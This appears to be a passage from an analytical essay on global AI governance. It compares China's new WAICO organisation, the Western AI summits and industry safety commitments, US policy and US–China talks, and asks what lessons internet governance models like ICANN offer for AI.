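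Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference where China released the action plan. The following year, on 17 June 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that preparations were accelerating as he presented a white paper called *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (Zhao, 2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the new body as a step to "practice multilateralism" and an answer to "the call of the Global South".

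### The organisation in Shanghai

Representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres in the audience. The agreement establishes an "independent intergovernmental international organization", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Some earlier accounts had called WAICO non-governmental, and a CGTN opinion piece (2025) had praised "its inclusion of corporate voting rights". Any state may join, and the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC's account of the agreement mentions no observer status for companies or civil society, although the Council can set up working groups and might include them there.

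The Council, in which all members sit, makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. According to Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer who reviewed the agreement article by article, two-thirds of the members must be present, and they first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting are enough. With 38 members, a meeting of 26 could therefore take a decision with 18 votes, fewer than half the membership. No member, including China, has a veto, so a small minority cannot block a decision as it can in the ITU.

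Eight more states signed at the end of July, and by August there were 38 signatories. SESEC's list of the first 37 has 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa are members, as are Iran, Cuba and Belarus. No G7 or EU country has joined. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised dismissed the signing as more of an optics exercise. They also said it had few African participants, but ten of the original 29 signatories were African.

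They had a better point about the lack of clear commitments. WAICO's three priorities are training and other capacity-building, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and helping the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact. None of these involves regulating AI developers. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but that is a Chinese pledge, not an obligation on members.

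WAICO had not settled its leadership when SESEC wrote, and Magliveras found no details in the agreement about what the Council's chairperson may do. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first to ratify it, nearly four months after the signing.

### Beside the UN or in place of it

WAICO is hard to reconcile with China's insistence that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described its founding as a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". In 2023 China had wanted governments to discuss creating a new institution within the UN, but three years later it founded WAICO, with 38 members and headquarters in Shanghai.

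China can answer that WAICO's members have committed to the purposes of the UN Charter and to supporting the UN's programme, and Guterres evidently did not see the signing as a hostile act. The two bodies also do different things for now. The UN's Dialogue has nearly universal attendance but hardly any money, while WAICO has a host government that is ready to pay for training. If WAICO sticks to courses, computing projects and introductions to suppliers, it will mostly help the UN. It would start to compete with the UN if its members agreed on technical standards or safety rules among themselves and then brought them to the UN already settled. The agreement allows for this, because its stated aims include "global governance" as well as cooperation.

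### Whose interests does a universal forum serve?

China's stated argument is that developing countries have too little say in AI governance. In *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary on the ratification, the state-run newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报) argued that AI governance was fragmented and that developing countries were seriously under-represented in it. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Chinese diplomats warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

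Many Western analysts see a different motive. CSIS argues that China's leaders regard UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and gain soft power. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Kynge, 2026) links China's ambition to set rules to the progress of its own models. An Asian diplomat quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) was more mildly sceptical, saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

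These analysts are surely right that a rule 193 states have to accept gives the United States less influence than one it writes alone or with a few allies. Such a rule would limit China's influence too, but China has less to lose because it has 15 per cent of the computing power, while the United States has 75 per cent. But this effect does not prove China's motive, and China could want both fairer representation and a weaker United States.

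Developing countries can have reasons to support the UN's role in AI governance without wanting China to lead. Most of them have to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download, and Chatham House points out that they neither develop nor fully control either. The Panel's members similarly traced the AI divide to countries' capacity to influence how the technology develops, as well as to access. In the UN, a small state at least has a formal say, and one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs always comes from a developing country. Speaking for the G77 and China at the launch, Iraq asked for practical steps on infrastructure and skills.

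WAICO's membership supports that view. Fewer than a third of the G77's 134 members have joined, and India, Nigeria and Egypt are not among the 37 on SESEC's list. Kazakhstan signed up to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals. Belonging to both may become harder, because in August Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not be in both camps (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). For a government in this position, a universal forum is attractive because neither supplier controls it.

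Critics in the internet debate pointed out that a government may not represent its citizens, and the developing countries' case has the same weakness. The gap between governments and everyone else in the Dialogue's consultations suggests that states may not put safety first when they negotiate on their own.

### Old language in a new market

China's vocabulary on AI comes largely from its position on the internet. In 2015 Xi told an internet conference in Wuzhen that every country had the right to choose its own path of online development and its own way of regulating it. China called the same idea "digital sovereignty" in a position paper it took to a UN meeting on digital security in July 2026, and wrote that countries have the right to "independently choose their paths of digital intelligent technology development". Stanciuc calls digital sovereignty the doctrine underlying WAICO.

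China's place in the market has changed more than its language about sovereignty. In the internet dispute, it depended on a domain name system whose root the United States supervised, and it invoked sovereignty mainly to defend itself, by justifying filtering at home and demanding a share of the oversight. China now also supplies AI, and its 2023 initiative asked those who sell AI abroad to respect their customers' laws and sovereignty. This reassures buyers who worry about American conditions, but it should apply equally to Chinese companies.

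China also has more to offer poorer states than it did in Dubai in 2012, when its allies wanted a telecommunications treaty that gave those states few direct benefits. Training places and cheap AI models are easier for a government to justify to its public than a treaty article on spam. Kenya did not sign the Dubai treaty, but it was one of WAICO's first 29 signatories.

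## Do summits and company commitments carry the internet's model into AI?

Western governments took a different route on AI from the UN and China. They agreed on principles in small groups, invited company executives to summits and asked developers to make public promises. Companies take part in nearly all of this, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), which follows AI diplomacy until mid-2025, concludes that states still set the agenda, negotiate the texts and decide how to carry them out. On that account, the process differs from the internet's multistakeholder model, although it can look similar because the line between governments and other participants may seem blurred.

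That description fits some arrangements better than others. Governments run the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They also work through the G7, whose Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for AI developers, and through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), now part of the OECD. But companies made their own safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and some of the largest run an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

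| Arrangement | Who may take part | Who sets the agenda | Who decides | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments, companies and others whom the host invites | The host government | Governments, on the declaration | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that choose to sign | The British and South Korean governments, with the companies | Each company, on its own limits | Nobody in law |
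| Hiroshima code | G7 governments; any developer may report | G7 governments | G7 governments on the text, companies on whether to follow it | Nobody |
| GPAI | 47 members, with outside experts in working groups | Member governments | Member governments | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that build the most advanced models | Member companies | Member companies | Members, under agreements with one another |

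GPAI and the Hiroshima process are run by selective groups of states. The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments are industry self-regulation, although two governments arranged the commitments. None of these gives civil society the kind of say in decisions that it has at ICANN, where representatives of individual users can join other groups in removing the board.

### Who came to the summits

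The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and digital rights groups, complained in an open letter that the organisers had marginalised the people AI would affect most. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe the Bletchley and Seoul summits as small meetings with too many senior people from technology companies and OECD governments. More civil society groups came to the Paris summit in February 2025, but most participants were still American or European. The New Delhi summit a year later was the first with a globally representative audience.

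As attendance widened, the hosts' interest in safety seems to have faded. Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and long-time participant in ICANN, wrote in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that the summits had become "roaring roadshows" at which hosts mainly wanted investment deals. He held the same view after New Delhi, where he thought governments had praised the global South but given civil society too small a role. His verdict is a little harsh on Seoul, where governments agreed to build a network of national AI safety institutes. It is fairer to New Delhi. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), which Wolfgang Kleinwächter wrote for DENIC, Germany's domain registry, reports that the United States signed a very general declaration there and avoided specific commitments.

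### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the number later reached 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating what level of risk from its models it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The signatories included China's Zhipu AI, so the commitments reached further than anything the G7 had agreed. But each company chose its own limits, and its only promise about outside scrutiny was to explain how, if at all, governments, academics or civil society took part in its assessments.

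About a dozen of the 20 had published a framework by the spring of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft at the deadline and finished it six months later. The companies' other promises were harder to check than publication. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Nobody had the job of deciding who was right, whereas in the .xxx case three arbitrators at least gave an opinion on whether ICANN had broken its own rules.

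Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities they find in their models. They have good reason to do this in private, because an open meeting is a poor place to describe an unfixed weakness. But outsiders learn only what the members choose to publish, and they have no vote on how the companies respond.

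### The G7 and the OECD

The G7's Hiroshima code of 2023 asks AI developers to manage risks, disclose what their systems can do and report incidents. Developers answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. DENIC calls the reports useful but of limited relevance, because some important developers feel no obligation to submit one. G7 officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian in June. The leaders did have a working lunch there with technology executives, after France had invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others.

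GPAI is older. According to Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, failed to win over the G7 and took the idea to the OECD. GPAI began in 2020 with 15 members and now has 47, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Academics, company staff and civil society experts sit in its working groups, probably the most regular role for outsiders in any of the five arrangements, but they can only advise. Many developing countries, particularly in Africa, also see GPAI as a Western instrument. The OECD rejects this charge, pointing to the openness of its tools. When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, they acknowledged the Hiroshima process and the AI summits but, as DENIC noted, did not mention the UN's work.

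### The American change of position

The United States helped to build most of these arrangements. CSIS traces American support from the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and GPAI in 2020, both during Donald Trump's first term, to the Bletchley Declaration and a UN resolution on AI that American diplomats led in 2024. But in February 2025, the second Trump administration declined to sign the Paris declaration. That September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

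This is only a partial reversal. American officials had defended the multistakeholder internet largely by opposing UN control of it, and in 2014 they ruled out an intergovernmental successor to their own oversight of ICANN. They still oppose UN control, and have reportedly proposed barring the ITU from work that supports AI governance. But the administration no longer supports an international alternative with a place for civil society, as earlier policy did. It would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology. Kratsios spoke of helping partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure.

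The administration gave its reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, where it wrote that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly influences them. Kratsios added that concern about existential risk, on which much of the case for global rules depends, was an "ideological fixation".

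The complaint about regulation doesn't fit well with what the UN has set up, since neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can bind anyone. The administration could answer that non-binding texts often become first drafts of binding ones. CSIS argues that the American rejection of global governance leaves a vacuum that China appears ready to fill. It also concedes that this rejection makes the Dialogue matter less in the near term, so the United States does weaken a forum it dislikes, even if it sent officials to the Geneva meeting.

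Washington has created a problem for its own export policy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut down its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut off every foreign user, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). A government that builds its "sovereign" system on American models has to consider whether it could also be cut off. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, were seeking reassurance about this, and that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

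American companies have only partly followed their government. Microsoft and Meta took part in the 2025 launch of the UN's Dialogue, while the United States stayed away. But Meta used the occasion to recommend the American plan to other countries. At Évian, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition that would set international rules. Canada agreed, and the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models.

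The US administration also still works with select groups of countries. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in June 2026* (2026) reports that it signed a G7 text on AI openness in 2026. At a Pax Silica summit in June, it joined 34 other countries in a statement favouring growth. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. It expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

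### Washington and Beijing

The same administration has also negotiated with China on AI. These talks are not multilateral under the classic definition Natorski uses, which requires at least three states coordinating under general principles. They are not multistakeholder either, because only the two governments take part.

Ryan Hass, a former White House official, called an earlier round of US-China talks on AI under President Biden "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda (Brookings podcast, *From Geneva*, 2026). In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to try again (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). This time the countries' trade negotiators did most of the coordinating. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was practical because the trade teams already met often, and the talks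 would probably deal with export controls. In September, however, American officials proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

The two presidents approved the incident channel and a regular dialogue later that month. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to AI. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing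 advanced models before release. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

David Edelman, another former official, argued in the Brookings podcast that such talks will stay at the front of AI diplomacy because these two countries have the most to gain and lose, and because larger organisations may be too slow. He also identified the talks' main weakness, which is that intergovernmental meetings generally do not include companies or civil society, even though private companies invented most of this technology and no state has a monopoly on it. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks for seven years. These are useful because outsiders can try out ideas that both governments can disown, but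 they give the outsiders no standing in the official talks. Other countries also have no standing there, although an incident serious enough for the alert channel could easily affect them.

### Is AI the same kind of problem?

Kleinwächter distinguishes two views of how far the experience of internet governance applies to AI. People from the internet community tend to argue that AI could not exist without the internet, so the principles they developed for it, such as openness, accountability and bottom-up policymaking, should apply to AI with some adjustment. People from AI companies, computer science and mathematics more often see AI as a new problem that needs new principles. In their view, AI's critical resources are data and algorithms, which nobody can coordinate globally the way ICANN coordinates names and numbers. Governments also have no agreed definition of AI governance, whereas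 the Tunis summit gave them one for internet governance.

The clearest difference between the internet and AI is that AI has no shared root. Even governments that resented ICANN needed domain names to lead to the same place for everyone, but two AI models can give different answers without breaking anything. Most governments want a choice of models, and many want one of their own. Mok writes that nobody sane wants "one world, one AI". He also points out that ICANN earns money from domain registrations, which pays for its open meetings and for training new participants.

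Parts of AI may still need common technical rules. At an IGF session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, described protocols that would let AI agents from different companies work together. Engineers could manage these protocols much as they manage internet standards. But a protocol for passing messages between agents does not ensure that either agent is safe, so the comparison with internet standards applies to a fairly small part of the problem.

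The internet also spread control among thousands of networks, whereas a few companies build the most capable AI. In principle this should make AI easier to govern, because an agreement among 20 developers could cover most advanced models, but those companies know far more about their systems than officials do. Cihon and colleagues warned in 2020 that global rules are hard to negotiate when a few states have much more at stake than others and when industry has much better information than governments. Both conditions apply to AI. Cheap models that anyone can download make governance harder still, since a developer cannot recall a copy already running on someone else's machine.

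Incentives also differ, which seems the most serious obstacle to copying the internet's model. A network that ignores the common addressing rules cuts its customers off from the people they communicate with, so networks mostly follow the rules without being forced to. An AI developer that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. At the same IGF session, Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would "come together and agree to limit themselves in some way".

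Internet operators are not always so cooperative when they bear the costs. Registries can sign their domain records so that computers can detect forged ones. About 99 per cent of measured users in Ghana can check such signatures, but the country's own .gh domain is still unsigned, according to CircleID's *Internet Governance*. AI companies sometimes have reason to want rules. A developer that already pays for safety work gains if its rivals must pay too, which may partly explain the appeal at Évian. Such rules could also keep smaller competitors out, and an American-led coalition would do little to restrain Chinese competitors.

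Even a company that wants to keep an agreement needs to know whether others are keeping it. Anyone can check whether a domain name works, but much of the work on AI safety happens inside companies. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised complained that outsiders see little beyond published frameworks and reports on particular models, and wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes. Evaluators can do a good deal with a company's permission, and all the large American developers except Meta and Amazon have agreements with the US government's testing centre. But a company can withdraw its permission, and only a state can compel it to hand over records or let inspectors into a data centre.

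This is why people keep proposing an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites under treaties. Edelman heard the idea in the corridors in Geneva and found it clear and powerful, though he doubted that one organisation could keep up with the technology. Another obstacle, according to Cihon and colleagues, is that international bodies tend to have either strict rules or wide membership, but not both. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its obligations so that the United States could join, but the country later left anyway. One alternative is to start with a few states and one narrow subject, though an AI agreement of this kind would be of little use without the United States and China.

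### What the internet's record can still teach

These differences do not refute a more modest argument, that AI governance can learn from the internet how to organise a discussion. *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023) draws lessons about bringing in different kinds of expertise, involving the global South from the start and giving civil society a voice. Mok, who rejects ICANN as a blueprint, agrees on the last point. He says civil society had a place in ICANN from the beginning, though it may be an imperfect one, and has not had that in AI governance.

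Another practical argument is that taking part in many forums is expensive. Kleinwächter counts seven platforms for discussing AI, including those of the UN and China and the Pope's encyclical of May 2026, with few links between them. Governments and companies can send someone to all the meetings. Cihon and colleagues noted that simultaneous meetings around the world were already a burden for civil society in 2020, and that scattered institutions limit what poorer states can do. Having several forums offers some protection, since a lobbyist who gains control of one does not control the others, but powerful companies are also the most able to send lobbyists to all of them.

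Pielemeier and colleagues therefore want the UN's Dialogue to use what the IGF has already built, including a network of more than 170 national and regional forums. They admit that the WSIS process has produced few tangible results and that the Dialogue will need ways to track participants' promises. A reply to Mok, summarised in CircleID's *Featured Blogs*, is more critical and cites more than a dozen disputes before ICANN's independent reviewers as evidence of structural failure. Those disputes can also count in ICANN's favour, because AI summits and the Frontier Model Forum have no reviewers to hear complaints against them.

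So far, even small connections between internet and AI governance bodies have been slow to form. In May 2026, participants at EuroDIG, a European internet governance forum, proposed that the IGF's planning group and the Scientific Panel exchange non-voting liaisons. According to DENIC, the only internet specialist on the Panel is its co-chair, Maria Ressa. The planning group met in Nairobi in June and deferred the proposal.
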